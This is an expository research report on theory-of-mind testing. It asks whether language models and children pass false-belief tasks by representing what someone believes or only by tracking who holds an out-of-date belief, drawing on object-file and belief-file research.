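# Do language models represent what someone believes, or only keep track of who believes something?

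## What a false-belief test measures, and how it can be passed without knowing what is believed

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others and use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists have tested for it since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and then mostly in children. In the last few years researchers have given the same tests to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The models often answer correctly, but people disagree about what this shows. A model that correctly predicts where someone will look for a lost object may represent what that person believes, or it may do something much simpler, such as keep track of who has a belief and whether the belief is out of date.

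The best-known test is the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the question is where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, since she did not see the move and still thinks the marble is there. Baron-Cohen and two colleagues (1985) introduced this version, which simplified an older test so that children with autism could take it (Bloom and German, 2000).

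The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the older test in 1983. In its usual retelling, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to another while he is gone. Wimmer and Perner showed children two sketches of this kind and asked where the owner would look. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Many labs have since repeated the test, and half of children pass it by about three years and eight months.

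The belief in the story has to be false, for a reason the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in 1978. He was commenting on experiments in which chimpanzees predicted that someone reaching for hanging bananas would fetch a box to stand on. The chimpanzees might have attributed a mental state to the person, or they might only have learned which actions usually follow which. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, describe Dennett's solution, which was to make the agent wrong about something and see whether the chimpanzee predicts the mistake. If Sally's belief were true, anyone who knew where the marble was could predict where she would go without considering her mind, but that method gives the wrong answer when her belief is false.

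Researchers add control questions to check that a child who fails has followed the story. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, told children about a dog, Spot, whose treat a cat moves from one box to another. Before the main question, they asked where the treat was now, where it was in the beginning, who moved it, and whether Spot could see it being moved. Children who answered any of these wrongly heard the story again. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990, in which Sally photographs the ball before Anne moves it and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The plot is much the same but involves no belief, so the task shows whether the plot alone is too hard.

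All of these controls do much more to prevent children from failing for the wrong reason than from passing for the wrong reason. They may even make the simplest shortcut easier to use, because a child who has just answered that the treat is in the green box and that Spot did not see it go there has already stated all the information the shortcut requires.

### The elimination argument

A child or a program that answers "the basket" could have got there in at least three ways. It may represent the belief content, which is that the marble is in the basket. Or it may only do holder-tracking, where it records that Sally, the belief-holder, has a belief about the marble and that this belief is out of date, but not what the belief is. It can still answer correctly, because if the marble is in the box and Sally is wrong, she must go to the only other place, the basket. Or it may ignore Sally altogether.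 The story usually mentions the basket before the box, so a rule like "name the first container" works for every story with the same structure.

Holder-tracking works here because the story has so few places to look. If there are n possible places, a system that has stored only the marble's real position and the fact that Sally's belief is out of date can rule out the real position. It has to guess among the other n − 1, so it is right with probability 1/(n − 1). That probability is 1 with two places, 1/2 with three and 1/3 with four.

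Adding more two-place stories does not help. A model that only tracks who holds a belief has a (1/(n − 1))^k chance of a perfect score on k stories with n places each. This is about one in a thousand for ten three-place stories, but with two places a perfect score is certain for any number of stories, whatever names and objects they use. The usual two-place test therefore cannot distinguish such a model from one that represents what is believed.

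Since 2000, William Fabricius and colleagues have made a similar argument against the tests on children. They argue that four- and five-year-olds use two rules, which they call perceptual access reasoning. The first is that someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who doesn't see it does not know. The second is that someone who knows gets it right, and someone who doesn't know gets it wrong. Neither rule involves a belief, even an out-of-date one, but a child who uses both will predict that Maxi goes to the empty cupboard.

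To address this, they added a third place, which Maxi has no reason to choose. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, report that 64% of 132 five-year-olds passed ordinary two-option tasks. With a third option, 61% still avoided the option that matched reality, but only about half of those chose only the one the character believed. Guessing between the two remaining options would also give half, but the comparison is loose because the experimenters asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option.

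Pesch and colleagues asked 85 children aged four and five one question per story, with up to four options. The table leaves out the children who named the real place or the real contents, because they did not yet treat the character as mistaken. It shows how many of the others named the option the character believed.

| Test | Expected from guessing | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
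| Three places | 50% | 32% (12 of 38) | 63% (24 of 38) |
| Four places | 33% | 26% (9 of 35) | 55% (21 of 38) |
| Three possible contents of a box | 50% | 76% (19 of 25) | 94% (33 of 35) |
| Four possible contents of a box | 33% | 74% (20 of 27) | 88% (29 of 33) |

Both age groups had done well on the two-place version. The five-year-olds' results with places seem to be a mixture of answers based on the content of the belief and guesses. If a share p of the children used the content and the rest guessed evenly, the share naming the believed place in a story with n places should be p + (1 − p)/(n − 1). This puts p at about a quarter in the three-place story and a third in the four-place one. This rough estimate from small numbers is far below what the two-place test suggests.

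The extra memory load of a third box is probably not the main reason for the drop. Pesch and colleagues measured working memory separately and found that it predicted success on the three-option task about the contents of a box, but not on the tasks about places. The children also got nearly all the control questions right.

The four-year-olds' results are harder to explain, because with three places they did worse than guessing, and no value of p gives that result. They favoured the irrelevant box, most likely because of the order of events. In this story the chocolate starts in the irrelevant box, then moves to the place where the character last sees it, then to the real place, and the children are asked where she will look "first". Fabricius and colleagues found the same effect when they compared nine runs of a three-place test, including two from an earlier study by Perner and Horn that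 had seemed to refute Fabricius's account. Among children who avoided the real place, 90% chose the believed place when the object had started there, compared with 39% when it had started in the irrelevant place.

Adding a third place is therefore not enough if the place where the character believes the object is always comes first in the story. A child following the order of events would score about 90% and appear to know what Maxi thinks. Tasks about the contents of a box have a different cue, because the box has a picture of plasters on it and the character believes there are plasters inside.

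### True beliefs and surface cues

Another test for a shortcut keeps the two places but changes what the character saw. In a true-belief version, Maxi watches the chocolate move, goes out, and comes back. He knows where it is, and a child who understands that should say so. A child following Fabricius's rules should fail, reasoning that Maxi cannot see the chocolate now, so he does not know where it is and will get it wrong. Hedger and Fabricius report three studies with 108 children that found roughly this pattern. Success on true-belief tests dipped at four or five, just when children start to pass the false-belief test, and recovered later. They conclude that children do not understand beliefs until after six.

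Other labs have also found the dip, but not everyone draws that conclusion. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, argue that the true-belief question is odd because everyone in the room saw where the chocolate went, so a child may suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most telling condition, the story had two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, which gave the true-belief question a point. Both characters had been out of the room, so a child following Fabricius's rules should get one of the two questions wrong, but the children mostly got both right.

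Fabricius replied that only the oldest children had done well in that condition, and that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were near chance, at 55%. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that this figure includes children who cannot yet pass a false-belief test. Among those who can, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. They admit that the analysis was exploratory, because they had not spelled out the logic of this condition in advance.

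Correct answers to true-belief questions are good evidence that a system doesn't simply treat a character's belief as out of date whenever they leave the room. They are weaker evidence that it represents what the character believes. When there are only two places, a system can also pass by marking each character "up to date" or "out of date". It then predicts that an up-to-date character will look where the chocolate is and an out-of-date one will look in the other cupboard. True-belief questions therefore show whether a system tracks when a belief has gone out of date, but leave open whether it represents what the belief was.

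A test can control for surface cues by balancing them across passages. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence was about what the character thinks or where the character looks, which place the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Always choosing the place mentioned first gets half of the passages right, and so does always choosing the place mentioned last. The best of the 41 models tested, all small by 2026 standards, scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, so order of mention cannot fully explain that model's score. But because every passage has only two places, a system could score 100% by recording only whether each character saw the move.

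Balancing the order does not remove every cue. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the rooms would reveal this cue, but counting words in the test passages would not, because the cue comes from what the model has learned about forks.

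### Four signs of content

A right answer may not be enough to show that a system represents what someone believes. A system that does should attribute beliefs that are specific, separable from their holder, sensitive to how the holder thinks of the thing in question, and usable in further inference. This list of four signs is this report's own, but its parts appear separately in the psychological literature.

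An attributed belief is specific if it picks out one possibility among several. For example, Sally thinks the marble is in the basket rather than the drawer or the coat pocket. The tests with extra places measure this specificity. When the order is balanced, a system can't pass them just by tracking who believes something, but it could still pass without representing a belief. It could store a simple link between Sally, the marble and the place where she last came across it, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly call a registration. The system could use this link to answer correctly with any number of places.

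A belief is separable from its holder if the two can vary independently. For example, Anne can come to think what Sally thought, and Sally can change her mind. *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs* distinguishes a content, *the toy is in Box 1*, from its attribution to a person, *A believes the toy is in Box 1*. Leslie (1994) divided an attribution further, into an agent, an attitude, an object and a description. The "belief files" described by the developmental psychologist Ágnes Kovács have separate slots for the holder and the content. A system without this separation might store "Sally-basket" as one unit and would have to learn "Anne-basket" from scratch.

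The third sign is that a belief depends on how its holder thinks of a thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) call beliefs essentially aspectual, meaning that they hold of a thing only under some descriptions. A link between a person, an object and a place cannot represent this difference, because Superman and Clark Kent are one object and are always in the same place. This is probably the hardest of the four signs to fake with simple tracking. The ordinary Sally-Anne story does not test for it, since everyone in the story thinks of the marble as the marble.

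A belief also supports inferences. If Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and hears that the basket has gone to the laundry room, she will go to the laundry room. Rakoczy (2022) puts this at the centre of ordinary "belief–desire psychology", in which people work out what someone will do from both what that person believes and what they want. Wimmer and Perner tested this in 1983. After the main question, the owner of the object wanted either to deceive a rival about where it was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly said where the owner would look then said, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to that place and the rival to the other one.

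That result is weaker than it looks when there are only two places. A model that only tracks who holds a belief can predict that the owner will go to "the other place", that the friend will go there too, and that the rival will go to the remaining one. The inference depends on the belief's content only if different content would change the answer and the answer can't be found by elimination. The laundry-room example meets that condition when the room holds several containers, each of which has gone somewhere different.

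### Matching the answers and matching the computation

According to Hu and colleagues, much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing the question of whether a model's answers match people's with the question of whether it reaches them by the same computation. Suppose a person sees someone take an action A and infers their mental state M by some computation f, so that f(A) = M. Given the same A, a model produces M′ by some computation f′. The first question is whether M′ matches M, and the second is whether f′ matches f.

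Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A lookup table that lists enough products gives the same answers as someone who can multiply. Each time it fails, an engineer can add the missing product, which raises its score without changing its method. They worry that something similar happens with commercial models, whose developers can train them on published test items once their failures are known. They also imagine a robot with a single instruction: if a red dot is in view, move an arm to the forehead. The robot passes the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own head. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that children use the robot's method.

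According to Hu and colleagues, most claims that models have a theory of mind rest on matching answers, and most claims that they lack one rest on altered stories meant to expose a different computation. Both kinds of claim can be right. Hu and colleagues think tests should target the computation, and the elimination argument is a good reason to agree. When the story has only two places, a system that represents Sally's belief and a system that tracks only Sally differ in the computation, f, but give identical answers.

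Whether a model represents the content of a belief is a narrower question than whether it computes as people do. A model could store what Sally believes, keep it separate from Sally, and draw conclusions from it, all by means that no human brain uses. People also take shortcuts. Hu and colleagues point out that people sometimes multiply from a memorised table, and researchers dispute whether four-year-olds do something similar with beliefs. If people handle an easy story by elimination, a model that computes as they do could pass the test without representing content.

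A model may fail a harder test even if it handles beliefs well, because every extra character, place or twist adds something to remember or work out. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control conditions for these demands and testing people instead of assuming that they get everything right. People scored 82.7% on Trott and colleagues' short passages, which suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

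Researchers mostly have to infer a child's computation from behaviour, but they can examine a language model's computation directly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual design. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "bat" can lose its connection with animals if "baseball" came before it. The numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could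 come next. Training consists largely of adjusting the model so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

A researcher can put a false-belief question to such a model by feeding it the story followed by "Sally will look for the marble in the" and comparing the probabilities it gives to the marble's starting and final places. Trott and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the final place from that of the starting place, so a positive number means the model gives the starting place the higher probability. That number measures the answer, M′. Evidence about f′ has to come from the activations, because any record the model has of what Sally believes while it processes the story must be among them.

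## Object files: following a thing without describing it

A record of Sally's belief could leave out what she believes. Vision scientists have argued since the 1980s that people often do something similar with objects, keeping track of a thing in memory without storing a description of it. Someone watching a dot in the sky may take it for a bird and then for a plane, without ever doubting that it is the same dot.

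Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs explained this in *The reviewing of object files* (1992) with the idea of an object file, a temporary mental record that follows one object through space and time. Leslie, Xu and colleagues describe the steps in *Indexing and the object concept* (1998). Paying attention to an object opens a file, which at first holds only the object's location. Colour, shape and other features may go in later. When the object changes, the visual system compares its new state with the one in the file. If the two are similar enough, the visual system updates the file, and the person sees one object that has changed. Otherwise the old file decays and a new one opens.

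Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment with letters in moving boxes. The viewer sees two boxes on a screen, and a letter appears briefly in each. The letters vanish, the boxes move, and then a single letter appears in one of the boxes for the viewer to name as quickly as possible. People named it faster if it had already appeared in that box than if it had appeared in the other one. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (2001) points out in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* that this advantage moved with the box instead of staying where the letter had first appeared. People had therefore stored the letter as information about that box.

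This is good evidence that people can attach information to an object they are following. It doesn't show whether they can follow an object with no information attached, since these files had a letter in them.

### Visual indexes

Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has four or five "visual indexes", each of which can attach to an object in view and stay attached as the object moves. He compared them to fingers. Someone who closes their eyes and rests a finger on each of several moving things may have no idea what they are touching, but can still keep contact with each thing and tell that one is to the left of another. The words "this" and "that" work in much the same way. A person can pick out one speck on a beach as "that" even when they could not describe it well enough to tell it from the specks around it.

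One of Pylyshyn's arguments for indexes concerns how people add to what they know about a scene. Suppose someone notices that an object in front of them has property Q. If they have stored the objects only as descriptions, they have to find the right entry by another property P they stored earlier, check that this object has P, and add Q to that entry. This fails if two objects have P, or if the object has since lost P. If an index *a* is already attached to the object, they can record Q(*a*), however much the object has changed.

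A description can also be wrong, as when someone takes a plane for a bird. An index doesn't represent the object as a bird or as anything else, so this kind of error can't arise, though the index can still lose the object or end up on a different one.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs suggested that an index might be the first phase of an object file, before any features are recorded in it, and Pylyshyn agrees. On this view, the index determines which object the file is about. The file holds whatever the person has recorded about that object, which may be very little.

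### Tracking identical crosses

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested whether people can follow several objects that look exactly alike. Seven students saw ten white crosses on a screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved randomly for 7 to 15 seconds. At some point a small square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key if that cross was a target. They had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the experimenters ended any trial in which their eyes moved.

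By then the targets looked just like the other crosses, so the students could recognise them only by having followed them from the start. With five targets, they still responded to 85.6% of target flashes. Across the whole experiment, they pressed the key for a non-target on only 4.9% of trials. If they responded only when they were still tracking the target, they were tracking about 4.3 of the five.

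The students might have managed this without indexes, by remembering where each target was and checking on them in turn. They would go to a target's last position, take the nearest cross to be that target, store its new position and move on to the next. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to make this method fail, with four targets among eight crosses that moved fast and stayed close together. They calculated how well the method would do on the movements they had shown people. Even if attention moved at the fastest speed anyone had reported, the method would score less than 8%, or less than 20% if it also predicted where each target was heading. Their most generous estimate was about 40%. The eleven people who took part correctly classified 87.1% of the flashes on targets.

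This is strong evidence against checking one target at a time, but it does not show that people have a small set of indexes. Pylyshyn concedes that people might store all the targets' positions at once, or have several separate beams of attention. Some vision scientists think there is no fixed number of trackers, and people lose targets because objects close together interfere with each other. *Multiple object tracking without pre-attentive indexing* (2024) also challenges Pylyshyn's explanation. These disagreements are about how people follow the targets. Researchers have directly tested a separate question, which is what people remember about the targets.

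In experiments by Brian Scholl, Pylyshyn and Steven Franconeri, objects changed colour or shape while they were behind a barrier or while the screen was briefly blank. People tracking the objects did not notice the changes. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, Pylyshyn (2004) gave each target an identity, such as a number or a starting location. People who had tracked the targets successfully were poor at recalling which was which. They tended to lose track of identities when objects came close together, and they confused targets with each other more often than with non-targets.

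The ordinary tracking test does not detect when a person mixes up two targets, because both are still targets and the score does not change. A high score is therefore good evidence that people have distinguished the targets from the other objects, but weaker evidence that they have distinguished the targets from each other. Later experimenters kept each object's identity visible while it moved. This helped, but people still could not identify every object they had tracked.

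The difference between following a thing and knowing its features seems to be one of degree. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, concludes that people have a higher capacity for tracking the positions of moving things than for tracking features such as colour and shape. There is also some evidence from the brain. In an experiment presented in the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* session, people tracked moving discs and in one condition also had to remember the discs' colours. The researchers measured an electrical signal that increases with the number of things a person is holding in mind. It depended almost entirely on how many discs people were tracking, and the number of colours had no reliable effect.

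### Infants who remember that something is there

Leslie and colleagues used indexes to explain how infants think about hidden objects. Their model separates individuation (telling how many objects there are) from identification (telling which object is which). Suppose someone takes objects out of a bag one at a time, shows each briefly and puts it back. A viewer who only has to count the objects can use a difference in colour to notice a new one and then forget the colour, but a viewer who has to say what the objects were must remember their features. In the model, assigning an index is enough for individuation, but identification requires features attached to the index.

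Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at an outcome and take a longer look as a sign that the infant did not expect it. In a design by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds see a screen hide a doll and then see a second doll placed behind the screen. They look longer if the screen comes down to show only one doll than if it shows two. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment and also changed an object's identity while keeping the number correct, and the infants did not look longer at that change.

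In *What Do Infants Remember When They Forget?*, Kibbe and Leslie (2011) separated the two kinds of memory more clearly. They showed six-month-olds a disk and a triangle on opposite sides of a stage, then hid them one at a time behind different screens. When they removed the screen where they had hidden the first object, the infants saw that object, the other object, or nothing. The infants hardly seemed to notice the wrong shape, but they looked longer if the space was empty, according to Medical Xpress' *Babies remember even as they seem to forget* (2011).

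A failure to look longer is weak evidence of forgetting on its own, because infants who are bored or can't see the difference will also fail to look longer. Boredom is unlikely here because the empty space held the infants' attention, and an inability to see the difference is unlikely because infants of this age can remember the shape of one hidden object. Káldy and Leslie (2005) had already found that they forget the identity of the first object when an experimenter hides a second. The new result was that they still expected something to be there.

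The infants probably remembered more about the object than that it existed. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) repeated the design with a human-like object and a non-human one, and found that six-month-olds remembered which category the first object belonged to, though not what it looked like. The disk and triangle in the earlier study are both non-human, so those infants could have remembered the object's category and still missed the swap.

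Older infants make more use of features. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants a shoe and a cup that came out from behind a screen one at a time. Twelve-month-olds seemed to infer that there were two objects, but ten-month-olds did so only if they had seen both together. In another study, twelve-month-olds who had seen a red disk and a green disk in turn expected two disks, but they did not look longer when the screen came away to reveal two red ones. They had apparently used the colours to tell that there were two objects without remembering which colours they were. When the objects differed in shape instead, the infants did look longer at two of the same shape.

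### How much a file contains

Philosophers disagree about what an object file contains and in what form. Green and Quilty-Dunn (2017), in *What is an object file?*, argue that a file has separate slots for different kinds of feature, such as colour, shape and orientation, and that each slot holds discrete symbols, more like the words in a sentence than the parts of a picture. If so, a file could lose an object's colour and keep its shape. Another view is that a file is an icon of the object. A picture of a red disk shows its colour and shape together, so this view makes it harder to explain how a file could lose only one of them. Some deny that the mechanism for picking out objects has any content, and treat it as part of how the visual system is built. Block (2023), in *Let's get rid of the concept of an object file*, would drop the concept.

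The infants who remembered an object's category but not its appearance fit the slot view fairly well, but they may not have been using the same kind of record as adults who track crosses. Leslie and colleagues point out that the infant experiments test memories lasting seconds or tens of seconds, while studies of adult attention often deal with fractions of a second. They leave open whether one mechanism explains both.

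If files do have slots, a slot can be empty. A file might have a slot for an object's colour with no colour in it, and the content slot in Kovács's belief files could also be empty.

### From objects to believers

The research on objects makes holder-tracking more plausible. People can distinguish several objects from everything else and find them again later while knowing almost nothing about them. A reader might likewise remember that Sally has a belief about the marble without remembering where she thinks it is. The red and green disks suggest how this could happen. A system could compare where Sally left the marble with where it is now, record that her belief is out of date, and then discard the first location, so that it uses the content of her belief without keeping it.

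So far this is only an analogy. Indexes attach to objects mainly by their location, and a belief has no location. Pylyshyn's indexes also last only while the object is in view, although the ones Leslie and colleagues propose can survive when a screen hides it. Anyone who extends the account to beliefs has to explain what keeps a record attached to the same belief over time. The obvious candidate is the believer, since Sally has a location, but then the system may be tracking only Sally and have no record of her belief. One test would be to give Sally two beliefs, one about a marble and one about a key, and let only one go out of date. A system with a single record for Sally could not distinguish the outdated belief from the current one.

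Researchers would also need to show that people can remember that someone has a belief after forgetting what the belief is. They could adapt Kibbe and Leslie's experiment by telling people which of several boxes Sally thinks the marble is in, then giving them so much else to remember that some forget which box it was. Those who still remembered that she had a belief should be surprised if she acted as though she had never heard of the marble, but not if she went confidently to a box she had no reason to choose. The experiment would need at least three boxes so that people couldn't work out the answer by elimination.

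Even then, a bare index would not be enough to pass a false-belief test. The system also has to record that Sally's belief is out of date, so it needs a file with at least one entry. That entry could come from comparing what Sally believes with the facts, or from detecting that she was out of the room when the marble moved. In the second case, the system would never have represented what she believes.

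## Attributing a belief before knowing its content

Recording that someone has a belief before knowing what it is may be an ordinary first step in attributing beliefs. A guest who sees the host hide a spare key among some flowerpots, but cannot see which pot, can still say that the host knows where the key is. In *Belief Files in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Kovács (2015) proposes that people can fill a belief file's slot for the holder before its slot for the content.

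Solving a false-belief problem then takes several steps. In the Sally-Anne story, the reader opens a file for Sally and works out what goes in the content slot, "the marble is in the basket". They must attach this content to Sally, not Anne, keep it separate from what they know themselves, and use it to predict what Sally will do. Each step can fail on its own. Kovács suggests that children with autism might have trouble opening a file at all, while typical three-year-olds might open one but fail to retain content that conflicts with what they know.

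Separate slots for the holder and the content also make it possible to change one without changing the other. Kovács imagines walking uphill with a colleague who is absorbed in an argument and has her back to a runaway shopping cart. You assume she hasn't seen it and get ready to warn her. She turns towards the cart, so you assume she has seen it and hold back. Then she turns back and carries on talking without moving out of the way, so you decide she never noticed it, and you shout. You have changed your mind about what she believes twice in a few seconds. Kovács thinks people could not do this fast enough if they had to start again each time by registering that someone there has a belief, so they must keep the holder in place and replace only the content. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how long starting again would take.

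### Tracking a belief or working it out when asked

The shopping cart also illustrates a distinction about when people attribute beliefs. In what Kovács calls continuous belief tracking, someone follows another person's beliefs as events unfold and keeps a record of them even after the facts change. In post hoc belief inference, they work out the beliefs only when they need them, for example when Sally comes back or an experimenter asks where she will look. They then have to remember what happened, in what order, and who was in the room.

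A correct answer to the usual question could come from tracking a belief continuously or from inferring it afterward. Kovács argues that people often track beliefs continuously, because adults and infants seem to anticipate what a character will do without being asked, and in one experiment the character's belief affected them even if the character never returned. She also expects people to sometimes infer beliefs afterward. In a scene with several characters, for instance, they may follow only those who seem to matter and reconstruct the others' beliefs later.

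Continuous tracking probably has limits that deliberate reasoning does not. Anyone can understand the sentence "Nobody believes the cat is in the box", but it includes no agent for the tracking system to open a file for. Beliefs that something is absent may also be hard to track. In a 2010 experiment by Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress, another character's belief that a ball was behind a screen affected people's reaction times about as much as their own belief did, but the character's belief that the ball was gone had no effect. One possible reason is that beliefs about absence are less useful for prediction. If Romeo thinks Juliet is in the chapel, he will go there, but if he thinks she isn't, he could go anywhere.

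In a language model that reads from left to right, the same distinction depends on where information about a belief first appears. The activations for the words of a story cannot depend on a question that comes after it, so if they already contain what Sally believes, the model has tracked her belief as it read. If that information first appears while the model processes the question, the model has worked it out on demand.

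### Telling belief files apart

Anyone who keeps several belief files needs a way to find the right one again. Kovács concludes that the index is probably the combination of the belief's holder and its content. She rejects the holder alone because people have many beliefs at once, and the content alone because several people can believe the same thing and the content may still be unknown. An object file has a pointer to something in the world, but a belief has no location, so a belief file would have an internal index made of its own parts.

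This theoretical proposal has a problem. If the content is part of the index, the index changes whenever the content does, so something else has to identify the updated file as the same file. An empty file would also lack half of its index. One possible solution is to divide the content into a topic, such as where the marble is, and an answer, such as the basket. The holder and the topic could then identify the file while the answer changes or stays blank.

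Kovács leaves open how much one file holds. If Sally thinks a cube and a ball are in the same place and then sees the ball move, an observer could keep both of her beliefs in one file and update part of it, or keep a file for each object and update only the ball's. Separate files would be quicker to update, but the observer would soon have many of them.

She also has other reasons for comparing belief files to object files only loosely. The two kinds probably differ in how many a person can keep, and a belief file can remain after its object is gone. If a toy dissolves behind a screen while Sally is away, an observer can drop their own record of the toy and still remember that Sally thinks it is there.

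### The switched boxes

Kovács calls a belief file "empty" when its content is underspecified. For example, the observer may know that Sally has a belief about which of two boxes holds her toy, which narrows down what the belief could be, but not know which box she has in mind. The holder can also be underspecified, as in "someone thinks the marble is in the box". The holder and content slots differ somewhat, however, because the observer probably deletes the file if "someone" turns out to be nobody, whereas Sally can go on believing that there is something in the box when there is nothing.

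Her main example is a variation on the Sally-Anne story. Sally looks into two identical closed boxes, one of which contains her favourite toy, but the observer cannot see inside. Sally leaves, and Anne switches the boxes. The observer now knows that Sally is wrong about where the toy is, without knowing where she thinks it is or where it really is. When Sally comes back and chooses the left-hand box, the observer can tell that she thinks the toy is there, and so that it is really in the right-hand one. The observer works out the facts from a false belief, which is the reverse of the usual order.

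In *A nonverbal false belief task* (1999), Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had built a test on this idea. They gave it to 28 children aged four and five and to seven chimpanzees and orangutans. One adult hid a reward in one of two identical containers while another adult, the communicator, watched. The communicator then left, and the hider switched the containers. When she returned, the communicator marked the empty container, which was now where she had seen the reward hidden, and the child or ape had to choose a container. The children's results closely matched their results on a spoken false-belief test in the same game. No ape succeeded, although the apes had passed control trials in which they had to use the marker, follow a moving container, and ignore the marker when they knew it was wrong. Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for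 children and apes*, found that apes also chose wrongly in a competitive version of the game. In one of its two forms, though, they looked at the unchosen container more often when the person's belief was false than when it was true.

Kovács also cites *Frontal and temporo-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2004) as evidence that adults draw this inference easily. Participants in its test don't know where the object is, so they don't have to set aside their own knowledge when they think about the other person's belief. The study gave this test to 12 patients with brain damage. Four patients with damage to the front of the brain made errors that seemed to come from more general problems with planning and self-control. Three with damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet made errors that were hard to explain in that way, which suggests that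 this region may be needed to represent beliefs, though the study had too few patients to establish this.

With only two containers, participants can pass all these tests by elimination, choosing whichever one the communicator did not mark. A third container would prevent this. Suppose the hider moves the left container to the middle, the middle one to the right and the right one to the left, and the communicator then marks the left. To find the reward, the participant has to infer that the communicator saw it hidden in the container that was on the left, and work out that this container is now in the middle.

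### Infants and a toy they could not follow

Adults may have learned through years of conversation to reason about beliefs whose content they don't know. Kovács, Téglás and Csibra (2021), in *Can infants adopt underspecified contents into attributed beliefs*, looked for the same ability in 15-month-olds. The two experimenters are called Ruth and Clara here. The infant sat on a parent's lap about two and a half metres from two identical boxes. Ruth lowered a toy between the boxes and put one hand into each at the same time, so that the infant couldn't tell where she left it. She then moved the boxes apart. In practice trials, she pointed to the box that held the toy and the infant went to fetch it, which showed the infant that Ruth knew where the toy was.

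In the main condition, Ruth hid the toy and left the room. Clara took it out of its box, showed it to the infant, and hid it again in the same secretive way. Then she invited the infant to find it. In the comparison condition, Ruth stayed to watch Clara show the toy and hide it again, then left just before the search. Each experiment had 24 infants, and every infant went through both conditions.

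The infants never knew where the toy was when they searched, so they had no good reason to prefer either box. The researchers predicted that Ruth's belief would sway them if she had missed the second hiding. An infant who had opened an empty file for Ruth could fill it in when Clara revealed the toy, and might then be drawn to the box where Ruth still thought it was. If Ruth had seen everything, the infants would again not know which box she believed held the toy, so her belief should not draw them to either side. An infant who followed Ruth's outdated belief did not find the toy, because it was always in the other box by then.

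The table shows how many of the 24 infants searched on the side where Ruth had left the toy.

| Experiment | What was new | Ruth missed the second hiding | Ruth saw the second hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic test | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | Clara hid a different toy the second time | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | Clara swapped the boxes before showing the toy | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | Clara swapped the boxes after showing the toy | 18 | 13 |

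In the first experiment, random choices would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time. The difference between the conditions was also reliable. The second experiment gave much the same result, although the infants were now looking for a toy that Ruth had never seen in the test. Kovács and colleagues think the infants were probably influenced by predicting where Ruth would search or point. The infants might also have recorded her belief as being about "a toy" in general.

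The other two experiments tested how the infants filled in the missing content. In Experiment 3, Clara swapped the boxes before revealing the toy, so it appeared on the opposite side from where Ruth had left it. To work out what Ruth believed, the infants would have had to mentally reverse the swap. They did not favour Ruth's side, and the two conditions did not reliably differ. In Experiment 4, Clara swapped the boxes after revealing the toy, when the infants could already have filled in what Ruth believed, and they again preferred Ruth's side. The difference between conditions was weaker this time (p = 0.062), just outside the usual threshold of 0.05.

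Kovács and colleagues conclude that infants can record that someone has a belief and fill in its content later, while that person is absent. They argue that simple links between a person, an object and a place cannot explain this, because the infants never saw Ruth and the toy together at a known place. This rules out the simplest kind of association, but the infants could still be using a registration with a gap in it, storing that Ruth last came across the toy somewhere and adding the place when Clara reveals it. The experiments are much more informative about whether infants store the holder and the content separately than about whether they represent that content as a belief.

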